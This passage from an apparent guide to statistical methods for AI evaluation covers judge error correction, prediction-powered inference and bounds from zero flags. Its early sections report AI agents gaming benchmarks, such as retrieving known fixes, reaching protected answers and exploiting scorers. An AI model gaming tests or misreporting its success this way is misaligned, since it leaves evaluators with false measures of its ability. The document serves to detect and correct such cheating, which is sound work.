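| Access to the answer | 70% / 84% | 42% / 95% | 62 |
| Guessable task | 93% / 86% | 44% / 94% | 19 |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 97% | 45% / 89% | 20 |
| Broken tools | 74% / 89% | 17% / 92% | 10 |

Some of these figures are very rough because there were so few real cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% on broken tools runs from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look better than they are.

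On several benchmarks, the scanners flagged a large share of transcripts in which people found few or no real faults. Often the scanners failed to recognize a deliberate part of the benchmark's design. CORE-Bench leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as broken tools. CVE-Bench tasks require agents to look for hidden information, so the scanners flagged nearly all of them for access to the answer. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5.4 flagged the simulated customer's messages as leaked information. In other cases, the scanners applied the rubric more strictly than people did and treated ambiguous evidence as a clear fault.

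Other scanners have done better at a different task, detecting misbehavior by the agent. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best ones caught 80% to 90% of real cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the other transcripts. Some of the examples came from agents prompted to misbehave, and their misbehavior may be easier to spot than faults in a benchmark.

A transcript that no scanner flags passes only by default, because the scanner may have missed the evidence or the transcript may not contain it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports a check that flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed the other because the agent's training-data script was not in the record.

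Luo and colleagues' 0% for GPT-6 Astra has the same limitation, because their judges treat every pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it. To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. That is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which were the hardest to classify.

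### Which passes to read first

Terminal-Bench's policy is to have a language-model judge read every passing run submitted to its leaderboard. People can rarely read that many, so they should start where invalid passes are most likely:

- **Unexplained jumps in the score.** Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training that leapt 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. The cause was a loophole.
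- **Contact with places where answers might be.** Luo and colleagues first run a simple program that flags use of outside websites, the project's history or files related to scoring.
- **Solutions that look copied or strangely different.** A near-copy of the reference solution may point to contamination. A success that looks nothing like the intended solution may be grader gaming, or just a good idea.
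- **Passes on broken tasks.** If the tests require a detail that the instructions don't mention, an agent that passes may have seen the answer.

Evaluators should also read a random sample of the remaining passes, because the list above covers only the kinds of cheating that somebody already suspects.

### Writing the rubric

The rubric has to specify whether an unsuccessful attempt to cheat counts. Suppose an agent tries to download the reference solution, gets an error and then solves the task honestly. *OWE-Bench* (2026) would count this as an exploit attempt if the agent's commands make its purpose clear. The rubric in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) would keep the pass, because its criterion is what the agent obtained. The first rule suits a study of how models behave, while the second is better for correcting a score, since the agent did earn the pass.

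Reviewers also have to decide how to treat intent. Luo and colleagues call an undeserved pass a violation only if there is evidence of a specific way of cheating, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. In one run, the agent received only the introduction of a web page but claimed that the article's list confirmed its answer. They judged the pass undeserved but not a violation, because nothing indicated that the agent was exploiting the scorer. A corrected score should exclude all undeserved passes, but a claim that the model cheats should rest only on violations.

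A broader rubric can give much higher rates. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents had broken the required procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes. Those agents reached the correct end state, and many users might accept the result.

The rubric should also match the rules the agent received. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that an old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Clearer rules reduced false flags. CAISI also found that it helped to start with reviewers that flag too much, have people check the flags, and then narrow the rubric with examples of what should and shouldn't count. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably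 more reliable on the hacking puzzles.

### Rescoring invalid passes

Once a person has confirmed an invalid pass, the evaluator can count it as a failure, discard the run, or close the loophole and run the task again. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* sets the score of such a run to 0 and lets submitters challenge the decision. CAISI suggests discarding the runs when cheating is rare and failing them automatically when it is common. (METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much this choice can matter.)

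In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an automated auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known fix. Jain's employer, Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, then reran the benchmark with the project history removed and internet access restricted.

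| Treatment of the retrieved fixes | Score for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | 32.2% |
| Discard those passes | 71.4% |
| Rerun with restricted access | 73.0% |

(The second and third scores follow from the 63%.) If the auditor was right, Opus could solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Counting those passes as failures would then greatly understate its ability, although it would correctly measure how often Opus succeeded without looking up the fix. Discarding them gives nearly the same score as the rerun here, but it might not in other cases. Composer 2.5's score fell even more in the rerun, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

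A rerun is the best option if the evaluator has the resources and the repair works. Luo and colleagues blocked the route to one protected answer and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts still reached the answer through a copy elsewhere in the environment. After they removed the copy, none did. The new runs also need to be reviewed. For the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside removed the leaked history from the affected benchmarks, then had a judge and people check the new runs for cheating, and found no significant amount.

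Rescoring on a scanner's word alone can make a score worse. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 runs pass, 100 of those passes are invalid, and the scanner has GPT-5.4's error rates for access to the answer. It flags 70 of the invalid passes and 144 of the 900 valid ones:

| Treatment | Passes left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Fail every flagged pass | 786 | 39.3% |
| Fail only the flagged passes that a person confirms | 930 | 46.5% |
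| Error-free review | 900 | 45.0% |

Counting every flagged pass as a failure makes the score less accurate than doing no review. Even if a person checks every flag correctly, 30 invalid passes remain.

The evaluator should publish both the original and the revised score. If only this system's revised 46.5% appears next to a competitor's unreviewed 48%, the competitor seems better, although this system scored 50% before the review. Publishing both scores lets readers compare the two systems' unreviewed results and see how much depends on the reviewers' judgment. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the share of undeserved passes alongside the score. *OWE-Bench* releases its 11 borderline cases, so readers who disagree with the decisions can recalculate the result.

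## Correcting a reported rate and comparing two systems

Reviewers can rescore runs only if there are few enough to read. When there are too many, the evaluator can leave the verdicts as they are and correct the overall rate using the error rates from an audit. This works fairly well for one system and a good scorer. Comparing two systems is harder because the scorer may make different errors on each.

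### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The formula for the measured rate, from the first section, is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The success check with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity reported 35.5%. The corrected rate is (0.355 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.85 = 30%, which is the true rate.

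With this check, a system that gets everything wrong scores 10% and a system that gets everything right scores 95%, so true rates from 0% to 100% correspond to a range of only 85 points. The numerator subtracts the initial 10 points, and dividing by 0.85 restores the full range.

The formula can also show that the error rates are wrong for the material. The error rates from the MLCommons jailbreak evaluator's labelled sample, which evidently didn't fit the benchmark's own responses, would correct its reported unsafe rate of 18.65% to −42%. Chance can push a corrected rate slightly below zero, but not that far. (When a scorer finds nothing at all, the correction fails for a different reason, which the next section covers.)

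### The interval around a corrected rate

A corrected rate is less certain than the measured rate, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues add up the variance from all three estimates. Suppose the check scored 1,000 outputs, and the evaluator has reference labels for 100 other outputs that are bad and 100 that are good:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
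|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.355 × 0.645 / 1,000 | 0.000229 |
| Specificity | 0.7² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 | 0.000441 |
| Sensitivity | 0.3² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 | 0.000043 |
| Total | | 0.000713 |

The 0.7 and 0.3 are the corrected shares of bad and good outputs. The square root of the total is 0.0267, and dividing it by 0.85 gives a standard error of 0.0314. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.2 points, so the corrected 95% interval is about 24% to 36%.

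An interval for the uncorrected rate uses only the first row and runs from about 32.5% to 38.5%. It is half as wide, but it excludes the true value of 30%. Scoring more outputs would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong number.

Most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the specificity, so labelling bad outputs helps most. Even with an unlimited number of scored outputs, the margin would only fall from 6.2 to 5.1 points. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

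bad outputs / good outputs ≈ (1 / measured rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In this example the ratio is 1.82 × 1.41, or about 2.6, so 200 labels should cover about 144 bad outputs and 56 good ones. This split reduces the margin to 5.7 points. A random sample of 200 outputs would contain about 140 bad and 60 good ones, so an evaluator with a random audit sample gains almost nothing from the rule here. The rule matters more when the labels come from a collection with a very different mix.

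With few labels, the simple interval can be too narrow. If a scorer makes no errors on 20 labelled outputs, for example, its estimated error rate is zero with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of labels, make a similar adjustment to the measured rate, and slightly shift the center of the interval. In the example, this gives an interval of about 23% to 36%. They tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 scored outputs, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except when it was near the value at which the two kinds of error cancel.

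### When the denominator is close to zero

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. When J is 0, the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate is, so no formula can recover the true rate from it.

A scorer only slightly better than that is nearly as useless. If the true rate is 30% and the evaluator overestimates the specificity by one point, the corrected rate is about 0.7 / J points too high. That is 0.8 points for the check above but 7 points for a check with a J of 0.1. A check with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity has that J, and with the same 200 labels its margin of error is about 80 points.

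Language-model judges can be this weak on difficult material. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with J ranging from 0.14 to 0.46. These values are low partly because people's preferences are hard to predict, so a judge with clear criteria may do much better.

Before correcting a weak scorer's rate, the evaluator should ask whether the scorer is useful. If the 200 labels came from a random sample, they alone would estimate the true rate with a margin of error of 6.4 points. Adding 1,000 automatic verdicts and the Rogan–Gladen correction only reduces the margin to 5.7 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the corrected rate to be more precise than the labels alone. This is true even with unlimited scored outputs and a true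 rate of 50%, where the method does best. None of the seven judges they tried on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the scorer's average on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the scorer's average error on the labelled ones.

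Suppose the evaluator labels a random sample of 200 outputs, 140 of them bad and 60 good. The check passes 14 of the bad outputs and fails 3 of the good ones, so it counts 11 passes too many. Its average error is 11 / 200, or 5.5 points. Subtracting that from the reported 35.5% gives 30%, the same result as the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the scorer. It starts from the labelled outputs' true pass rate and adjusts it:

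estimate = labelled true rate + λ × (measured rate on unlabelled outputs − measured rate on labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate that uses only the reference labels. The method uses the λ that minimizes the variance, so a poor scorer gets little weight.

With 1,000 scored outputs, a separate random sample of 200 labelled ones and a true rate of 30%, the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper give these margins:

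| Method | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 65%, specificity 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.7 points | 24.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.0 points | 8.5 points |
| PPI++ | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |

With the weaker scorer, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary prediction-powered inference are both worse than using the labels alone. PPI++ is slightly better than the labels alone with the weaker scorer and clearly better with the good one. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the scorer is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts.

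They also compared the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. They used 10% of the human choices as labels and hid the rest. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points. PPI++ seems to have done better than the other two methods mainly because it gave little weight to the judges, which were weak here.

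### What has to stay the same

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled outputs as on the scored ones. Prediction-powered inference assumes this of the scorer's average error, which depends on the true rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the labels come from an easier set of tasks, where 60% of outputs are good. The check with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would report 61% there, an average error of 1 point. Subtracting 1 point from the 35.5% reported on the harder benchmark gives 34.5%, which is still 4.5 points too high. Rogan–Gladen would still give the true rate, 30%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the rate to be estimated was 50% and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as the true rate among the labelled outputs ranged from 25% to 75%.

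PPI++ is the better choice when the evaluator can label a random sample of the outputs being scored. Rogan–Gladen is more useful with an older set of labels, or one that deliberately over-represents a rare kind of output, provided the scorer has the same error rates on the outputs being scored. A sample chosen for difficulty can have quite different error rates, as the hard cases in Crayton's audit showed, and neither method works when it does.

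### Reusing one system's labels for another

Rogan–Gladen can also require much less labelling than prediction-powered inference, which needs new labels for each system. If the scorer's sensitivity and specificity don't vary between systems, the evaluator can measure them on one system's outputs and use them to correct every other system's score.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut with two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Judging models read each answer's reasoning without the final choice and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key provided the true labels. One third of the questions served as labelled data. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen was:

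| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it well behind Qwen. The judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Using Qwen's labels to correct both scores nearly tripled the error in the comparison.

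The reason is simple. When two systems share the same sensitivity and specificity, the specificity cancels out of the difference between their corrected rates, leaving:

corrected difference = measured difference / J

A shared correction can therefore enlarge a difference but never reverse its sign. If the scorer puts the wrong system ahead, the correction increases that system's apparent lead. With a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers, the correction multiplied the measured difference by about 2.6. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem if it uses shared labels. Fiedler shows that in this case it needs a λ of 1 / J to be unbiased, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

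PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but its interval for biology excludes Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points. The estimate was almost the same (+13.7) with the study's other judge, Gemma 4 31B. This suggests that the labelled third of the questions favoured Gemma by chance, since PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is poor.

The biology judges may look worse here than they would in ordinary use. They assessed the reasoning, while the true labels depended only on the final choice, so a judge that rejected a right answer for unconvincing reasoning was counted as wrong. Even so, the result shows that a scorer's error rates can depend heavily on which system's answers it scores.

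Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with an interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the evaluator shouldn't share labels between the systems. Sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero. This happened in mathematics, where the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen although the two models were practically tied. The check also requires labels for both systems, so sharing saves much less labelling unless the evaluator can reuse the result for later tests of the same systems.

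### Limiting the error rates to a range

Sometimes an evaluator knows only ranges for the sensitivity and specificity. The simplest approach is then to correct the rate using the most extreme combinations. Suppose the measured rate is 35.5%, the sensitivity is between 90% and 99%, and the specificity is between 85% and 95%. The lowest corrected rate, 24%, comes from the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity. The highest, 36%, comes from the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity. This range doesn't account for sampling error.

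Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into the estimate. Their method finds the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make the observed verdicts and labels most probable. Without limits, a small set of labels can produce implausible error rates, so they allow only error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the labels. For the check that passed 14 of 140 bad outputs, the false-positive rate would have to be between about 8% and 14%. The intervals narrow as the number of labels grows.

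A 75% interval will often miss the real error rate, which biases the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce variation between samples. Their method's mean squared error, which combines the two, was up to about 9% lower than other methods'. A second version groups outputs by how confident the judge is and estimates the error rates separately in each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's.

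Those are best cases, mostly with few labels. A 30% lower mean squared error also means the typical error is only about 16% smaller. The grouping seems to help more than the limits. This makes sense, because the limits come from labels the method already uses, while the judge's confidence is new information.

### The error in a comparison

A scorer's signed error is the measured rate minus the true rate. In a comparison, the measured difference is wrong by the difference between the two systems' signed errors:

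signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

Suppose two systems both truly pass 30% of the tasks. The scorer's sensitivity is 95% for both, but its specificity is 95% for the first system and 85% for the second, perhaps because the second system's wrong answers are more convincing.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% |
| Correct passes | 28.5% | 28.5% |
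| False passes | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Measured rate | 32% | 39% |
| Signed error | +2 points | +9 points |

The second system appears to be 7 points better. Running more tasks would make this gap look more certain without bringing it closer to zero.

The same applies to two versions of a prompt given to one system, because rewording the prompt can change the style of the answers and therefore the scorer's errors.

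### A 9-point effect that shrank to 2

Crayton tested whether follow-up messages make models more likely to invent facts, using six models and 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. A neutral message asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others pressured it, for example by insisting that the film was real.

In the balanced audit of 288 responses described earlier, the scorer's F1 was 0.916. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false flags and the missed events. Here that is 240 / (240 + 18 + 4). F1 leaves out the responses that the scorer correctly left unflagged, so it doesn't measure how often harmless responses are flagged.

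That rate differed widely between prompts:

| Prompt | False flags, among responses without an unsupported claim | False-positive rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | −4.2 points |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | +2.1 points |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | +4.2 points |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | +10.4 points |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | +2.1 points |

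On this sample, a comparison of the first two prompts would be wrong by almost 19 points. But the counts are small, and the differences in false-positive rate among the six prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.105). Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in that rate between two prompts would take about 292 responses per prompt that contain no unsupported claim.

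A second audit, which provides stronger evidence, covered 300 combinations of model and question, each with the same set of follow-up messages. One message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge without insisting that the film, city or scientist existed. This message raised the rate of invented facts over the neutral message by 9.3 percentage points in the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to +7.8) in the reference labels. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points too high (interval 1.3 to 12.8), so most of the apparent effect came from scoring differences.

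The reference labels came from a language model, Mistral Large 3, and nobody checked them against human judgments. Using a second model, MiniMax M3, also gave an effect of 2.3 points. This agreement is reassuring, but both models could be making the same mistake.

Another comparison shows how much the choice of reference matters. The scorer reported an increase of 11.3 points over the neutral message for the message that insisted on the thing's existence and asked for a direct answer. With Mistral's labels as the reference, the increase was only 7.0 points, which would mean the scorer exaggerated the effect considerably. With MiniMax's labels it was 10.7 points, close to the scorer's figure.

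Crayton also tried to correct this comparison with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using separate error rates for the two prompts. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The error rates were estimated from only 48 labelled responses per prompt, far too few for a useful correction. Labelling the 300 pairs directly gave a much narrower interval.

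Correcting scoring errors doesn't make two rates comparable if the prompts set different tasks. Crayton's "existence" prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so an invented plot could be a reasonable response. Comparing results from that prompt and the neutral one therefore doesn't measure the effect of pressure.

### Whether errors cancel in rankings

A common defence of imperfect scorers is that every system gets the same scorer, so the errors cancel and the ranking is right even if the scores aren't. This is true if the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system. The measured difference is then J times the true difference. With a J of 0.85, systems that truly pass 30% and 50% of the tasks get 35.5% and 52.5%. The 20-point lead shrinks to 17 points, but the order is correct. (Small leads become harder to detect, especially if J is low.)

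The argument fails if the scorer's error rates differ between the systems, and even a small difference can matter when the systems are close. Suppose one system truly passes 30% and another 33%, and the scorer's sensitivity is 95% for both. If its specificity is 90% for the weaker system and 94% for the stronger one, both score about 35.5%, and the 3-point lead disappears. If the specificity for the stronger system is any higher, the ranking reverses.

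Fiedler's other results show that an accurate difference can be misleading, because it can come from two very inaccurate scores. On law questions, Mistral Large judged that Gemma 3 got 72.3% right and Qwen 69.8%. The true rates were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the measured lead of 2.5 points was close to the true lead of 2.6. But when Gemma 4 31B, a better judge by its J, scored the same systems, Gemma 3 came out 4.0 points behind. The errors cancelled only for Mistral Large, and an evaluator could not have known this from the scores alone. Lee and colleagues also found cases on Chatbot Arena where the raw verdicts put models in the wrong order and correction improved the ranking.

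MLCommons relies on cancellation in two ways. It grades systems against a fixed reference system, and it reports a "resilience gap", the increase in a system's unsafe rate when attackers disguise the requests. Maple and colleagues use the same evaluator and underlying requests with and without the disguise. Across all eight systems, the gap was 7.57 points.

A fixed reference helps if the evaluator is too strict with every system. But it can't correct errors that affect one system's responses more than the reference's, and the resilience gap has the same weakness. Suppose that 7% of responses are truly unsafe, whether the requests are plain or disguised, and that the evaluator catches 84% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses to plain requests but 12% of safe responses to disguised ones, it will report unsafe rates of 10.5% for plain requests and 17.0% for disguised ones. The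 reported gap is 6.5 points, although disguising the requests made no difference to the true rate.

These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that the whole measured gap is an error. But some results suggest that the evaluator's errors depend on the attack. Maple and colleagues had to exclude one of the twelve attacks because of a limitation in the evaluator. Three of the eight systems also had negative gaps, meaning they appeared safer under attack. Maple and colleagues list evaluator effects as one possible reason, along with genuine robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, and refusals triggered by the form of the attack. Human labels for the same systems' responses to plain and disguised requests would help separate these explanations.

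If a grade depends on the ratio of two systems' unsafe rates, the evaluator's errors do not cancel out, even when its error rates are the same for both systems. Suppose the reference system is actually unsafe 10% of the time and another system 5%, and the evaluator catches 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 12.9% and 8.95%, so the second system appears to have about 70% of the reference's unsafe rate instead of half.

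Scoring errors are fairly unlikely to account for a large lead. An evaluator can estimate how large the lead has to be by deciding how much the scorer's error rates might plausibly differ between the systems. If about 70% of both systems' outputs are bad, and the false-pass and false-fail rates could each differ by 5 points, the measured difference could be wrong by up to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 points, which is enough to explain a 3-point lead but not a 20-point one.

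### Labelling both systems on the same tasks

When two systems have similar rates, the best evidence comes from labelling both systems' outputs on the same tasks, as in Crayton's second audit. The evaluator can then apply prediction-powered inference to the difference between their rates.

Suppose the two systems from the earlier example run on 2,000 tasks and score 32% and 39%. Reviewers label both systems' outputs on another 200 randomly chosen tasks from the same source, without seeing the scorer's verdicts or knowing which system produced which output:

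| In 200 labelled tasks | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 7 | 21 |
| False fails | 3 | 3 |
| Passes too many | 4 | 18 |
| Average error | +2 points | +9 points |

Scoring errors add 7 points to the second system's measured lead, so its corrected lead is zero. The 95% interval is about −6 to +6 points if the verdicts and errors on the two systems are independent. They are often correlated, because the same task tends to be easy or confusing for both systems, and this narrows the interval. To account for the correlation, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each task before averaging.

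The 400 labels show that the 7-point lead isn't reliable, but not that the systems are equal. The evaluator would need more labels, a better scorer or a larger difference to claim that one system is better.

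## What a result of zero flags can show

When a detector flags nothing, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate can be higher. How much higher depends on how many outputs the detector checked and how many real events it misses.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector that never makes mistakes finds no violations in 100 independent conversations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, all 100 would be clean 37% of the time, so the result is compatible with a 1% rate. At 5%, all 100 would be clean only 0.6% of the time.

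The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a completely clean result has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 100 conversations it gives 3%, and the exact value is 2.95%.

The approximation is poor for very small samples. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. One of their examples is a treatment to prevent the hearing loss that the cancer drug cisplatin can cause in up to 31% of patients. If none of seven patients loses hearing, the bound at 90% confidence is 28%, which is just below 31% and so suggests that the treatment helps. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such small samples that a treatment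 is harmless.

Some papers report a two-sided 95% interval instead, which raises the bound to about 3.7 / n. One is *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit that ran AI agents repeatedly on business tasks. Its upper bound on the damage rate is 36.9% for tasks with no damage in 8 runs and 20.6% for tasks with none in 16. It labels these tasks "no damage observed", which is more accurate than "safe".

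### Adding missed events

If the detector has sensitivity s and raises no false flags, it flags an output with probability p × s. Zero flags therefore limit p × s to about 3 / n, and the bound on the true rate becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

After 100 clean trials, the bounds are:

| Sensitivity | Highest true rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 59% |
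| 2% | No limit |

At a sensitivity of 20%, the agent could be breaking the rules in up to about one conversation in seven. At 2%, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so a result of zero flags doesn't rule out any rate of rule-breaking.

Epidemiologists use the same adjustment. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a survey of coronavirus infections in England, planned 476 tests in each local area. It assumed a sensitivity of 65%, lower than the roughly 70% in clinics, because people would take their own swabs. If all 476 tests in an area were negative, the survey could exclude a prevalence above 1.2% there, which matches the two-sided version of the formula.

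The protocol also assumed that the test gave no false positives. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that this is the usual assumption when a disease is rare, because investigators follow up every positive. It is also the cautious assumption when there are zero flags. A detector that sometimes flags harmless outputs is more likely to raise at least one flag, so getting none is slightly stronger evidence. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-flag rate of 1%, the bound after 100 trials with no flags would be about 10% instead of 15%, but only if the 1% is correct.

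The formula can also help evaluators choose a sample size. Meletis and colleagues describe how veterinary surveys start from a "design prevalence", the lowest infection rate the survey should be able to detect. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a violation rate of 5% using a detector with 20% sensitivity. The chance of at least one flag in 100 conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.20)^100, or only 63%. Raising it to 95% takes 299 conversations.

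### When the sensitivity is uncertain

An audit only estimates the sensitivity. Physicists have the same problem when they search for rare particles and find none. *Multiplicative scale uncertainties in the unified approach for constructing confidence intervals* (2008) points out that the upper limit depends on both the number of events and how precisely they know the detection efficiency.

A simple way to include this uncertainty is to use the lower limit of the sensitivity in the formula. If that limit and the upper limit on the flag rate each have 97.5% confidence, the combined bound has at least 95%. For 100 clean trials, the upper limit on the flag rate is then 3.6%:

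| Real events caught in the audit | Estimated sensitivity | Lower limit | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% | 63% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% | No limit |

The first two audits give the same estimate, but with the smaller one, a result of zero flags shows little about the true rate. In the last row, the sensitivity may be zero. A detector with zero sensitivity flags nothing even if every conversation contains a violation, so a result of zero flags can't put an upper limit on the true rate, however many conversations are checked.

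### Why the usual correction fails at zero

The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the expected false flags, then scales up the remainder to account for missed events. With zero flags and a detector that has 20% sensitivity and 100% specificity, there is nothing to scale up, so the corrected rate is 0 / 0.20 = 0%. If the specificity is 95% instead, the corrected rate is −0.05 / 0.15, or −33%.

The standard interval fails too. The variance of a measured rate of 0% is 0 × 1 / n = 0 for any sample size n. With a specificity of 100%, the other two sources of variance also disappear, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on testing whether a parasitic disease has disappeared, gives a formula with the same flaw. Its upper limit on the expected number of positive tests is R + z√R, where R is the number observed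 and z depends on the confidence level. The limit is therefore zero when R is zero. The rule of three avoids this because it uses the exact probability of seeing no events.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the correction had failed when the gate for their ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations. They conclude that bounding the true rate from a 0% result requires independent human data.

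Zero flags can't limit the defect rate if the gate's sensitivity is unknown. But even when one correction fails at zero flags, another method may work. If an earlier audit had shown that the gate caught at least half of the defective conversations in comparable material, zero flags in 100 conversations would limit the defect rate to about 6% without any new labels. The earlier audit would still need reference labels, so some evidence has to come from outside the gate, but it doesn't have to come from the same 100 conversations.

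Zhang and colleagues are right to be pessimistic about their own gate. It had no connection to the judge's quality ratings and missed all 23 confirmed defects, so its sensitivity may be zero. They measured a recall of 22% on another batch, but this means the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, and catching a problem once is easier than flagging every conversation that has it. If the gate had independently had a 22% chance of catching each of the 23 defects, the chance of missing them all would have been only 0.3%.

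They also list the 100 unflagged conversations as evidence that the gate's recall is at most 3.7%, but that figure is an upper bound on how often the gate flags a conversation. Calculating recall would require knowing how many of the 100 conversations had a defect.

### A clean benchmark or a single failure

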